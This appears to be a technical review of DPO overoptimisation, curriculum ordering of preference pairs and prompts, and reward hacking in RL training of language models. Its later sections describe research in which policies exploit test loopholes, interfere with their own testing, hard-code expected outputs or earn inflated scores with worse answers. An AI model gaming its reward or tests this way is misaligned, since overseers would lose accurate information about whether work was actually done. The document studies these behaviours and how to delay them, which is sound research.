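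$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

A response has a positive implicit reward if training has made it more likely and a negative one if training has made it less likely. With $\beta=0.1$, a margin of 1 between two responses means that the ratio of their probabilities has changed by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000. The loss is the same whether the policy achieves this by making each token of a 100-token preferred response about 10% more likely or by making the rejected response less likely.

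DPO can overoptimise even though it generates no new text during training and has no frozen reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, attribute this to how little the loss constrains the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, all equally likely under the starting policy, and the data contain one comparison, in which the first response beat the second. A policy with probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0 has the same loss as one with 0.09, 0.01 and 0.9, because the loss depends only on the ratio between the first two probabilities, which is 9 to 1 in both cases. But the second policy gives the third response, which nobody has judged, 90% of the time. In ordinary RLHF, a reward model's wrong estimate for an unseen response does harm only if the policy finds that response, whereas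 in DPO the estimate directly sets the response's probability.

The team checked this with a small recurrent network that chose paths through a tree and learned from a single comparison between two paths. DPO moved much of the probability to paths that were not in the data. Two related methods, IPO and SLiC, did the same. IPO pulls each pair's margin towards a fixed value, and SLiC stops pushing a pair apart once its margin is large enough.

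### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

To see whether language models behave in the same way, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of summaries. They used all three losses and seven values of $\beta$, which gave policies at a wide range of KL divergences. Instead of a gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to the one in the dataset on 256 test prompts.

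For all three losses, the win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell. With a weak penalty, most runs performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse as their KL divergence kept growing. This is a direct measurement of overoptimisation. A smaller experiment with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on dialogue data showed similar trends.

The curve that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had fitted to PPO, $R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$, also described these win rates. Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, and $\beta$ is a fitted constant, not DPO's penalty. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-$n$ law, fitted about equally well. The results therefore support a win rate that rises and then falls as $d$ increases, but they don't favour either formula.

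At the same $\beta$, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its starting point than the larger models, performed worse, and showed signs of overoptimisation almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to overoptimisation, and with IPO it hardly overoptimised. This is consistent with the PPO experiments, where increasing the size of the reward model, but not the policy, delayed the decline. In DPO, however, one model serves as both the policy and the implicit reward model, so their sizes can't vary separately.

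The smaller models also relied more on length. For each trained model, the team fitted the log-probability ratio (the implicit reward divided by $\beta$) as a multiple of response length and measured how much of the variation length explained. Length explained far more in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the two larger ones, and more in models of every size when a strong penalty kept them close to their starting point. Rafailov and colleagues propose that a model with little room to change, because it has few parameters or a small KL budget, learns the simplest feature that separates preferred from rejected responses and extrapolates from it. WorldPM's ordinary reward models showed the same dependence on size.

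A weaker penalty therefore reduces reliance on length but allows overoptimisation. A 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with a length correction in its objective still overoptimised, perhaps more than without the correction.

Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs had a visible relationship to the win rate. A DPO schedule that lowers the loss or raises this accuracy has therefore not been shown to produce a better policy.

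### Which pairs are too hard for a given model

The Curriculum-RLAIF experiments suggested that how difficult a preference pair is depends on the model being trained on it. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in DPO in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* and concluded that a model gets worse when it is trained on pairs beyond its capacity.

The researchers first tested whether an example's difficulty is stable across models and training samples. For each of 300 held-out pairs, they found the training step after which the implicit reward margin stayed above 0.4. Four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, each trained ten times on different samples of the data, learned the pairs in much the same order.

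Finding that step requires scoring every pair after every update, so they switched to a measure that takes less compute. They split the dataset in half, trained a model on each half with DPO, and recorded its loss on the pairs in the other half. They did this for three random splits and averaged each pair's three losses, treating pairs with a higher average as harder. The resulting ranking correlated at 0.92 to 0.93 with the order of learning.

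They then trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on two datasets: UltraFeedback, and a smaller, cleaner set of 7,000 pairs called Argilla. Each run used all the pairs in random order, all the pairs from easy to hard, or only the easiest 50% or 60% in random order. They measured each model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark. The reward model ArmoRM judged the answers.

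In the easy-to-hard runs, the win rate rose until training reached the hard pairs, then fell. Across the four models on UltraFeedback, training on the hard pairs reduced the win rate by 9.4%. When training used only the easy pairs, shuffling them worked about as well as sorting them by difficulty. Most of the benefit therefore came from leaving out the hard pairs, and very little from sorting the easy ones.

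The team tested three other explanations for the decline on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Reversing the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs did not prevent it, so they concluded that mislabelling was not the main cause. Mixing random pairs into every batch did not help either, which is evidence against the abrupt change in the kind of data as the cause. Raising or lowering the learning rate neither reduced nor delayed the decline.

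Reversing the labels of all the hard pairs is a weaker test for mislabelling than it looks, because if a third were mislabelled, the reversal would leave two thirds wrong. The hardest pairs that Gao, Li and colleagues print do include plain labelling errors. One prompt is a request to punctuate a short phrase about a ferry trip. The rejected response does so, while the preferred one also adds a long, unrequested description of the Alaskan coast. Training on such a pair teaches a model to pad its answers. Pairs closer to the point where performance began to fall were correctly labelled, but they required skills such as adding large numbers or translating Japanese into Filipino, which a 7-billion-parameter model may lack. Pairs thus seem to be too hard either because they are mislabelled or because they require skills the model lacks.

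### The match between difficulty and capacity

If missing skills are part of the problem, larger models should be able to use more of the data. Gao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters ten times each on the Argilla pairs, ordered from easy to hard. They then fitted a parabola to the win rate over the course of training. The fitted curve peaked after 64% of the pairs for the 3B model, 71% for the 7B model and 81% for the 14B model.

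The trend fits the capacity explanation, but in a sorted run the amount of training increases along with difficulty. Rafailov and colleagues' models also peaked partway through the data, even though it was not sorted by difficulty. Larger models were less prone to overoptimisation in that study, so a later peak might only mean that a larger model tolerates more DPO of any kind. The learning-rate test is evidence against this, because if the decline came from moving too far, smaller steps should have delayed it. But that test used only one model, which was not among the three in the size comparison. Training each size on equal numbers of easy and hard pairs would give a clearer answer.

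Pairs that were easy for a small model were usually easy for a larger one, but a 7-billion-parameter model did somewhat worse with a difficulty ranking made by 3-billion-parameter models than with its own. The result was the same in Curriculum-RLAIF, where the ranking came from a much larger model instead.

Gao, Li and colleagues used the finding to develop Selective DPO, which trains on the easiest half of UltraFeedback, from easy to hard. For the Mistral model, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 12.5% with ordinary DPO to 28.9%. The length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the result would be if both answers were equally long, rose less, from 15.1% to 27.1%. The model did worse at skills that the discarded pairs exercised. Its accuracy on GSM8K's mathematics problems was 14.5% after Selective DPO, compared with 30.4% after ordinary DPO, although the team found that some of its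 answers were correct but in the wrong format. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of half brought accuracy back up to 28.6%.

All these measurements concern the quality of the policy's answers. The team didn't compare the implicit reward with a gold reward during training, so the study doesn't establish that hard pairs cause reward hacking. They acknowledge that Selective DPO tends to produce longer responses, which suggests that easy pairs can teach an exploitable preference too.

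### Imitating the hard pairs instead of dropping them

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* starts from the same observation, that DPO on hard pairs does harm, but proposes keeping the pairs and changing the loss. It attributes the harm to the fact that DPO can lower the probability of both responses in a pair, as long as it lowers the rejected one's more. This is especially likely when the responses are nearly alike, because much of the change that lowers the rejected one's probability also lowers the preferred one's. Rafailov and colleagues had found that some drop in probability accompanies improvement, and that quality falls only when the drop is too large.

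The proposed method, MixDPO, measures difficulty by the gap between the ratings that a language model gave the two responses when the dataset was built. It sorts the pairs by that gap and applies DPO to those with a gap of at least 0.5. On the rest, 7,387 of about 61,000 in UltraFeedback, it uses supervised fine-tuning on the preferred response alone:

$$-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x,\,y_{w,<t}),$$

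where $y_{w,t}$ is the $t$-th of the response's $T$ tokens. This loss can only make the preferred response more likely, and it ignores the rejected one.

The team compared MixDPO with ordinary and Selective DPO, using GPT-4.1 as the judge. The table sets its results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model beside those that Gao, Li and colleagues had reported for the same model and dataset:

| Results from | Method | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
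|---|---|---|---|
| Gao, Li and colleagues | DPO | 15.5% | 18.2% |
| Gao, Li and colleagues | Selective DPO | 25.3% | 24.9% |
| *Small-Margin Preferences* | DPO | 16.8% | 9.4% |
| *Small-Margin Preferences* | Selective DPO | 30.4% | 8.9% |
| *Small-Margin Preferences* | MixDPO | 36.7% | 14.4% |

In the later comparison, Selective DPO nearly doubled the raw win rate but slightly lowered the length-controlled one, as would be expected if most of its advantage came from longer answers. However, the comparison may not have been a fair test of the method. On a version of Llama 3 that already followed instructions well, Selective DPO scored a win rate of 1.1%, against 20.3% for ordinary DPO, which looks like a failed run.

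MixDPO had the highest length-controlled win rate, and the team believes the supervised stage counteracts the drift towards long answers. But on Arena-Hard, the same Llama model won fewer comparisons after MixDPO (16.6%) than after ordinary DPO (20.4%).

The method is also sensitive to how many pairs get the supervised loss. Raising the threshold to a gap of 1, which covers about a quarter to a third of the pairs, cut the win rate to 25.5%. Raising it to 1.5, which covers about half, cut it to 2.6%. Imitating every preferred response, without DPO, gave 1.7%. UltraFeedback's preferred responses are evidently better than the rejected ones but not good enough to imitate in bulk. In another test, the team applied DPO to the hardest tenth of the pairs and the supervised loss to the next-hardest tenth. The win rate was 30.3% and the length-controlled rate 8.7%, so the gain depended on applying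 the supervised loss to the right pairs.

The two studies agree that DPO on the hardest pairs is harmful, and their explanations are compatible. A model that can't identify why one translation is better than another may still learn something by copying the better one. The studies disagree about whether the hard pairs are worth keeping, and their methods also single out different pairs. Selective DPO excludes half of UltraFeedback based on which pairs are hard for a particular model, while MixDPO reroutes about an eighth based on fixed ratings. Gao, Li and colleagues found that rating gaps overlapped heavily between the pairs their measure classed as easy and hard, although the later team reports a clear correlation between the two measures.

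MixDPO is a promising alternative to filtering, but its advantage rests on few training runs and varies between benchmarks, so it does not yet justify rejecting filtering. Its evaluation, like Selective DPO's, covers only final quality. The length-controlled win rate corrects for one known way to exploit the judge, writing longer responses, but neither evaluation tracks quality against KL divergence.

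### Curri-DPO and the moving reference

The other way to handle difficulty is to change the reference policy as the pairs get harder. Pattnaik, Maheshwary and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Alignment using Curriculum Learning & Ranked Preferences*, used datasets with four rated responses per prompt, here called $R_1$ (best) to $R_4$ (worst). Their method, Curri-DPO, trains in three stages:

1. $R_1$ against $R_4$, the largest gap in quality.
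2. $R_1$ against $R_3$.
3. $R_1$ against $R_2$, the smallest gap.

The model from each stage becomes the reference policy for the next. Adding the three remaining pairs, such as $R_2$ against $R_3$, brought very little gain.

Updating the reference has two effects that follow from the implicit reward. When a stage begins, the policy and its reference are identical, so every implicit reward returns to zero and every pair to the weight of one half that it would have at the start of training. The policy is also free to move away from a new starting point. In the exact solution, if the stages teach rewards $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$, the final policy satisfies

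$$\pi_3(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{(r_1+r_2+r_3)/\beta}.$$

If all three rewards were the same, this would be equivalent to one run with a penalty of $\beta/3$. A staged reference therefore restrains the policy less, and Rafailov and colleagues found the most overoptimisation under weak restraint.

With a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model, Curri-DPO scored 7.43 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn chat, and its win rates on other chat tests were up to 7.5% higher than those of standard DPO. These scores measure final quality. Standard DPO used only one pair per prompt, so the main comparison combines the effects of more pairs, their order and the moving reference model.

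### Extending the curriculum to safety training

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) separated some of these effects. The paper points out that Curri-DPO ranks pairs only within a prompt, so an "easy" pair from one prompt can be harder than a "hard" pair from another. Its measure puts all pairs on one scale. The untrained model answers each prompt, and a pair is easy if that answer resembles the safe response more than the unsafe one.

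Their method, Staged-Competence, divides the ranked pairs into three stages and updates the reference between them, as Curri-DPO does. Within each stage, it draws batches from a pool that grows from the easiest pairs to all of them. At step $t$ of $T$, the eligible share is

$$c(t)=\sqrt{(1-c_0^2)\,\frac{t}{T}+c_0^2},$$

with $c_0=0.01$. Half the pairs in a stage are thus eligible after a quarter of its steps.

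The experiments used three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters from which other developers had removed the safety training. All methods learned from the same cleaned pairs, and with one exception they took the same number of steps. GPT-4o-mini then judged how often the models gave harmful responses on three safety benchmarks. The averages below cover all the models and benchmarks, with three training runs per method:

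| Method | Reference | Order of pairs | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | Fixed | Random | 23.5% |
| Sequential | Fixed | Easy to hard | 19.3% |
| Curri-DPO | Updated twice | Easy to hard between stages, random within them | 19.1% |
| Growing pool | Fixed | Drawn from a growing pool | 13.9% |
| Staged-Competence | Updated twice | Drawn from a growing pool within each stage | 9.9% |

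Sorting the same pairs from easy to hard lowered the rate by about 4 points. This comparison has the shuffled control that Curriculum-RLAIF lacked, so it is better evidence that order can matter in its own right. The growing pool helped more, but it changes more than the order. A pair at position $d$ in the ranking, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest, becomes eligible only when $t/T$ reaches about $d^2$. If batches are drawn evenly from the pool, its expected number of appearances, relative to the average pair, is

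$$\int_{d^2}^{1}\frac{ds}{\sqrt s}=2(1-d).$$

The easiest pairs appear twice as often as the average pair, and the hardest almost never appear. Part of the benefit may therefore come from training less on hard pairs, as Gao, Li and colleagues would predict.

Staged-Competence also lowered the average success rate of five jailbreak attacks, which are designed to elicit harmful answers from a model, from 37.4% to 20.9%. Accuracy on held-out preference pairs rose by only 1 to 3 points. As in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, that accuracy was a poor predictor of how the policies behaved.

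Kumar and colleagues also compared sizes within the Qwen3 family. The method reduced harmful responses by 1.6 points at 1.7 billion parameters, 13 at 4 billion and 29 at 8 billion. This suggests that a curriculum matters more for larger models, whereas Curriculum-RLAIF's absolute gains shrank with size. But each size had a single run, and one developer had removed the safety training from the two smaller models while another had removed it from the largest. Standard DPO did worst on the largest model, which may be due as much to how the safety training was removed as to the model's size.

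The study measured harmful behaviour on unfamiliar prompts, not exploitation of a reward. With five passes through the data per stage, the Yi-1.5 model's answers became slightly worse, which Kumar and colleagues attribute to overoptimisation of the preferences. They cut its training to four passes. The gap in log-probability between safe and unsafe responses grew to about 2.5 times the gap under standard DPO, as a repeatedly updated reference would allow. Without a curve of answer quality against KL divergence, it is unclear how close the other two models came to the same decline.

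## The order of prompts in policy training

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own responses, so a developer can order only the prompts, not pairs of responses. The order determines how capable the policy is when it is trained on each prompt, and therefore which ways of earning reward it can use. A hard prompt is usually one that the policy rarely answers well. In coding experiments with an exploitable reward, starting with easy prompts made hacking begin earlier. Developers are usually advised to start with easy prompts because a policy can't learn from reward unless it sometimes succeeds.

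### Why easy prompts help at the start

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that GRPO's uninformative groups, in which every response earns the same reward, are most common on the problems from which the policy has the most to learn. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of $G$ responses contains at least one correct answer with probability

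$$1-(1-p)^G.$$

A group of 16 attempts has a 97% chance of containing at least one success when $p$ is 20%, 15% when $p$ is 1% and 1.6% when $p$ is 0.1%. Cai and colleagues therefore count how many attempts a policy needs to solve each problem. When most of the data consists of problems still unsolved after 256 attempts, they keep easier problems in the data so that batches still contain some successes.

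Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*, measured how much the easier problems help. They used GRPO with automatic checks of the answers and split each dataset into trivial, easy, medium and hard problems. Blocksworld is a planning puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, Countdown asks for a target number built from given numbers, and MATH is a set of competition problems. The table gives the percentage of test problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model solved:

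| Training | Blocksworld, medium | Blocksworld, hard | Countdown, hard | MATH, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 17.6 |
| Hard problems only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 18.1 | 38.2 |
| All levels, shuffled | 83.3 | 21.1 | 18.1 | 46.3 |
| All levels, strictly easy to hard | 45.2 | 5.8 | 31.5 | 46.7 |
| All levels, gradual shift to hard | 95.3 | 32.9 | 41.0 | 48.7 |

On Blocksworld, the model learned nothing from training on hard problems alone, and most of the improvement came from including trivial problems. Without them, a model trained on a shuffled mix of the other three levels scored only 15.5% on medium problems and zero on hard ones. Countdown is a partial exception, since the model learned as much about hard problems from training on them alone as from the shuffled mix.

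The strict order did worse than shuffling on Blocksworld. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained in the strict order solved every trivial problem and none of the others, whereas after shuffled training it solved 94.1% of the medium ones. Parashar and colleagues attribute such failures partly to forgetting and partly to spending too much time on trivial problems, where a policy can settle on short answers and simple patterns that bypass reasoning. They call this reward hacking, though they measured only accuracy and did not count exploits.

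Their remedy is to keep several levels in play and move the emphasis. Number the levels from $k=0$ (trivial) to $k=3$ (hard). At step $t$ of $T$, the chance of drawing a problem from level $k$ is proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x_t-k)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),\qquad x_t=3\left(\frac tT\right)^{b}.$$

With $b=0.5$ and $\sigma=0.5$, 88% of the problems are trivial at the start of training. A quarter of the way through, 49% are easy and 49% are medium, and by the end 88% are hard. The table shows the best of three settings for each task. On hard Blocksworld problems, the other two settings scored 10.5% and 2.0%, below the shuffled mix, so a gradual schedule helps only if its pace suits the task.

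### When order makes no difference

In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) found no consistent benefit from any prompt order. They generated arithmetic and logic problems whose difficulty they could set exactly, trained models of 0.6 to 9 billion parameters on the easier levels, and tested them on harder ones. Every schedule had the same number of updates. In one typical comparison, they trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on problems with one to five reasoning steps. On problems with eleven or more steps, its accuracy rose from 3% to 27% with shuffled training and to 28% with an easy-to-hard order.

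That model could already solve 39% of the five-step problems before training, so it succeeded often from the start even with shuffled batches. The Qwen model had almost no early successes on Blocksworld. An easy-first order can help most when the policy fails at nearly everything except the easy problems, and even then a shuffled mix that includes easy problems may provide most of the benefit. *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (2025) likewise reports that whether easy-to-hard or hard-to-easy works better in mathematics depends on the model, the task and the measure of difficulty.

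All these experiments both rewarded and measured correct answers. When a policy can also earn the reward by cheating, the early successes that get learning started may be hacks.

### Coding runs with a loophole

Deng and colleagues built SimHack to study that case. They recorded 325 GRPO runs in which Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters trained on medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a site of programming exercises. The reward came from a flawed test rather than a learned reward model. A response earned 0.5 points if its code compiled and 3 more if the code passed either the proper tests or a weaker check available through a loophole. In 305 runs, the loophole let the policy interfere with its own testing. In the other 20, code could earn full reward by handling only the examples shown in the prompt.

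The runs covered 33 recipes, which differed in settings such as model size, prompt order, learning rate and the number of responses per prompt. The onset of hacking, at the 50% threshold, varied widely between recipes. A policy that hacked more before training could take much longer to reach onset, so forecasts had to account for the recipe and could not rely on the initial hacking rate alone.

### How the simulator works

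SimHack leaves out the language model's weights. For each prompt it stores three probabilities: that a response is correct, that it is a hack, and that it is neither. Deng and colleagues estimate the starting values by sampling many responses before training. The simulator then repeats four operations at each step:

1. Take the prompts that the schedule assigns to this step.
2. Draw a number of correct, hacking and other responses for each prompt from its current probabilities.
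3. Compute each response's advantage, which is its reward after GRPO's usual scaling within the group.
4. Use the advantages to update the probabilities, including those of prompts outside the batch.

The update works on logits. Let $\Delta_t$ be the change so far in the log-odds of a correct response and of a hack, each relative to "other". Apart from a smoothing term, the rule is

$$\Delta_{t+1}=\Delta_t+\eta_t\,(A_t\odot\Delta_t+b_t),$$

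where $\eta_t$ follows the learning rate and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The term $b_t$ adds new changes, and $A_t$ strengthens or weakens changes that have already built up. Both depend on the responses just drawn and on learned numbers for how strongly success on one prompt affects another. Deng and colleagues fit those numbers to a few real runs.

An example with invented strengths shows one update. Suppose a policy answers a prompt correctly 10% of the time and hacks 5% of the time, and that 16 responses include two correct ones and one hack. These three earn 3.5 points each. The other 13 compile but fail, and earn 0.5. The mean is 1.06 and the standard deviation 1.17, so every rewarded response, honest or not, has an advantage of

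$$\frac{3.5-1.06}{1.17}\approx 2.08.$$

Averaged over the group, the push towards correct answers is $2\times2.08/16=0.26$, and the push towards hacking is half that, 0.13. If these pushes go straight into the log-odds, the new probabilities are:

| | Correct | Hack | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10% | 5% | 85% |
| Drawn | 2 | 1 | 13 |
| Change in log-odds | +0.26 | +0.13 | |
| After | 12.5% | 5.5% | 82.0% |

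A harder prompt might have a 1% chance of a correct answer and the same 5% chance of a hack. If the 16 responses include one hack and no correct answer, the hack has an advantage of 3.87 and raises the log-odds of hacking by 0.24. The probability of hacking rises from 5% to 6.3%, and the chance of a correct answer falls slightly. A single hack has almost twice the effect on the harder prompt because no correct answer in the group also earns a reward.

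Since the update also changes the policy's behavior on other prompts, the simulator can rank prompts by how much a hack on each one increases hacking on the others. This ranking may not match how common the hacks are. In the runs with visible examples, clear hard-coding of the expected outputs was at first much rarer than ordinary wrong solutions that happened to pass the examples, but hard-coding came to dominate.

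### Predicted and actual onsets

For the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model that all used the same random prompt order. They predicted the onset for eight recipes with the 4-billion-parameter model and compared the predictions with ten real runs of each recipe. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, less than half the error of an estimate from five real runs of the same recipe. The rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85, compared with 0.67 for the five-run estimates.

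One recipe, which uses a lower learning rate, makes the average error look slightly better than it should. Its error is exactly zero for both the simulator and the five-run estimate, possibly because most of its runs never reached the threshold and were assigned the final step as their onset. Over the other seven recipes, the simulator's average error is 12.9%, still less than half that of the five-run estimates.

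The method also saves compute when a developer has several schedules to compare. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, roughly as much as three runs of the larger model, and each further simulation takes almost no compute. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to screen a collection of prompt orders and chose four hand-designed ones that it predicted would delay hacking. They then trained real policies on these and on four simpler orders: random, easy first, hack-prone prompts first, and hack-prone prompts last.

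Hacking began 96.6% later on average with the four selected orders than with the simpler ones, or after nearly twice as many steps. Before hacking began, the policies trained with the selected orders also produced slightly more correct solutions, a relative gain of 4.7%. All the orders used the same set of problems, so the delay is strong evidence that order alone can change when hacking takes over.

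The 96.6% delay is harder to interpret because the comparison group includes easy-first, which reached onset earlier than many of the alternatives. The delay relative to a plain random order may be larger or smaller. Because the measured benefit is a delay, it mainly helps a developer who stops training at the first signs of widespread hacking.

The early onset with easy-first is unlikely to be a fluke, because its timing was unusually consistent across runs. When Deng and colleagues used five easy-first runs to predict the median onset of the other five, the average error was 8.8%, compared with 45% for the order that put hack-prone prompts last.

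### Are correct answers too rare late in training?

Deng and colleagues suggest that an easy-first order concentrates hard prompts late in the run, when there are few correct responses to compete with hacks. The worked example supports this idea. With eight correct responses in the group of 16, the push from a single hack would fall further, to 0.06, because correct responses raise the group's average reward and the hack's reward exceeds that average by less.

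Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, directly tested the effect of scarce correct answers. They trained two models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, on LeetCode problems with a similar loophole and the same point values. The models first attempted hacks that mostly failed, then tried to solve the problems honestly for about 15 steps. Honest attempts earned little on medium and hard problems, and the models returned to hacking, this time successfully. Both models showed this pattern across five random seeds.

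Wu and Tang then gave the models easier problems. The 4-billion-parameter Phi model kept solving them honestly and never returned to hacking, but the Llama model, which solved fewer of them, did. In a second test, they limited the number of correct responses that could contribute to each update to between 10 and 50. Lower limits made hacking take over sooner in both models. This is good causal evidence, because the limit reduced the competition from honest solutions without changing the problems.

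This evidence supports the mechanism, but neither test changed the order of the prompts. A policy that reaches the hard prompts late has also had more practice by then, so it should solve more of them than it would have at the start. If scarcity alone caused the hacking, a hard-first order should lead to hacking at least as early as an easy-first one, but the comparison of four simple orders did not include a hard-first order. The explanation is therefore a reason to keep solvable prompts in every batch, not to reverse the curriculum. Parashar and colleagues' gradual schedule does this for much of the run, though it can end with batches that are nearly all hard prompts.

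Some of the effect may also come from how Deng and colleagues measure onset. They count hacks among the responses sampled at each training step, so the count depends on which prompts the schedule has reached. If a policy hacks on 30% of responses to easy prompts and 60% of responses to hard ones, its hack rate is 45% in an evenly mixed batch, which is below the threshold, and 60% in a batch of hard prompts, which is above it. An easy-first order could therefore cross the threshold as soon as the hard prompts arrive, even if the policy doesn't change at that moment. Testing every policy on one fixed set of prompts throughout training would separate changes in the policy from changes in the prompts.

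### More responses per prompt

Hacking also began sooner when the policy generated more responses to each prompt. Deng and colleagues compared groups of 16, 32 and 64 responses. Their explanation is that when hacks are rare, a larger group is more likely to contain one that training can reinforce. If each response has a 0.5% chance of being a hack, the chance of at least one hack is 7.7% in a group of 16 and 27% in a group of 64.

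Discovery alone is not enough to speed up learning, because one hack makes up a smaller share of a larger group. GRPO's division by the standard deviation tips the balance. On a prompt with no correct answers, if a share $h$ of the responses are hacks, the push towards hacking is

$$h\sqrt{\frac{1-h}{h}}=\sqrt{h(1-h)}.$$

Because of the square root, frequent small pushes add up to more than occasional large ones. With a hacking probability of 0.5%, the average push per step nearly doubles, from 0.019 for groups of 16 to 0.036 for groups of 64. Without the division by the standard deviation, the average push would barely depend on group size.

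The same calculation applies to rare correct answers, so larger groups should also speed up the learning of correct solutions on problems that the policy can occasionally solve. On problems it can't solve at all, they speed up only the learning of hacks. Measuring onset in steps also somewhat exaggerates the danger of larger groups, because a step with groups of 64 uses four times as many responses as a step with groups of 16. If hacking starts after half as many steps, it has taken twice as many responses to appear.

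### Choosing prompts by their reward

A large industrial experiment offers evidence for using harder prompts. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained models of about 25 and 150 billion parameters with PPO at ByteDance. Rewards for some tasks came from automatic verifiers, which checked answers by running code, for example. For the rest, a generative reward model compared the policy's answer with a reference and scored it from 0 to 1, where 0.5 meant that the two were equally good. For reasoning tasks, the reference was a known solution. For tasks such as creative writing, an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model chose the best of several answers from the starting policy as the reference.

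The team first added five million new prompts to an existing million, but the policy did no better than before. Its test scores peaked at around step 3,500 and then declined. The policy scored above 0.5 on about 90% of the new prompts, which should have meant that its answers were better than the references. But many of the high-scoring answers the team read were worse than the references and contained patterns that inflated the score. Hacking was more frequent and more severe at higher scores.

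They responded with a selection method called Pre-PPO, which ranks the new prompts by reward within each type of task and adds the lowest-scoring 10% to the original million. In the ablation with the smaller model, the policy trained on this set matched the baseline up to step 2,000, then kept improving until step 4,000 while the baseline levelled off. Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts gave worse results than keeping 10%, so the benefit did not come from the quantity of data. Shen and colleagues don't report a run with a random 10% of the new prompts, which would have shown how much the ranking contributed.

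The second change concerned order. Training began with coding prompts alone, because unit tests were the rewards least open to exploitation. Mathematics came in gradually, followed by everything else. Coding performance passed the baseline's plateau within 1,000 steps. For the larger model, the overall score on the harder test set shows how much each change added:

| Training | Overall score |
|---|---|
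| Original prompts, PPO | 34.0 |
| With Pre-PPO selection | 35.1 |
| With selection, and coding and mathematics first | 35.4 |

Most of the gain came from prompt selection. The early emphasis on coding and mathematics raised scores mainly in those two subjects, by a little over a point each. With both changes, the overall score in a human evaluation rose from 64.4 to 67.6.

The argument for this order is that some kinds of reward stayed useful longer than others. Test scores on tasks with automatic verifiers rose throughout training. On tasks where the reward model could compare answers with a known solution, scores rose until about step 2,800. Where the reference was only the best of several sampled answers, they peaked at about step 2,100 and then fell. If a reward will eventually mislead the policy, it makes sense to spend fewer steps on it and to start with rewards that stay useful longer.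 However, Shen and colleagues infer hacking from these curves and from reading answers. They did not count hacks under each order, and a score can also fall because training on other tasks interferes.

They offer a second explanation. Verifiers, and reward models with known solutions, can detect small differences between similar answers, whereas the reward model for creative tasks responds mainly to large ones. Learning coarse distinctions first may make fine ones harder to learn later. The team has not tested ordering prompts directly by how small a difference the reward can detect.

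### An expert audit of reasoning

In *Offline-Online Curriculum RL for Multimodal Reasoning*, Deng, Du and colleagues (2026) report less hacking from a method that does move from easy to hard questions. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about charts, diagrams and other images. To grade difficulty, they had a GPT model attempt each question ten times. The first stage contained questions the GPT model always answered correctly in a few steps, and the last contained questions it answered correctly at most once.

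Ten experts then reviewed 500 answers from each of four benchmarks. They counted a correct answer as reward hacking if more than half of them found clear errors, contradictions or shortcuts in its reasoning. In one case, a rival model's answer gave the right trade between two people, although its reasoning was uncertain about what one of them had to offer. The new model's reward hacking rate was lower than those of two other reasoning models, Vision-R1 and R1-OneVision, by an average of 2.5 to 4.7 percentage points, depending on the benchmark.

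The audit is careful, but it compares whole systems. Besides ordering questions from easy to hard, the new method rewarded correct intermediate steps and turned multiple-choice training questions into open-ended ones, so the model couldn't guess among the options. Either change could reduce flawed reasoning behind correct answers, whatever the order of the questions. The team's ablations suggest that the reward for correct steps improved accuracy, since the score on a visual mathematics benchmark fell from 69.8 to 67.5 without it. The team didn't test a version with the same rewards and shuffled questions, so the audit can't show that the easy-to-hard order reduced hacking.

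### What makes a prompt hard

The three projects seem to give conflicting advice about hard prompts, but they use different rewards and mean different things by "hard" and "hacking":

| Study | Reward | A hard prompt | What counts as hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues (SimHack) | Coding test with a loophole | The policy rarely solves it | Exploiting the loophole |
| Shen and colleagues | Verifiers and a reward model with references | The policy's answer gets a low reward | High scores for worse answers |
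| Deng, Du and colleagues | Correct answers and correct key steps | A GPT model rarely solves it or needs many steps | A correct answer with flawed reasoning |

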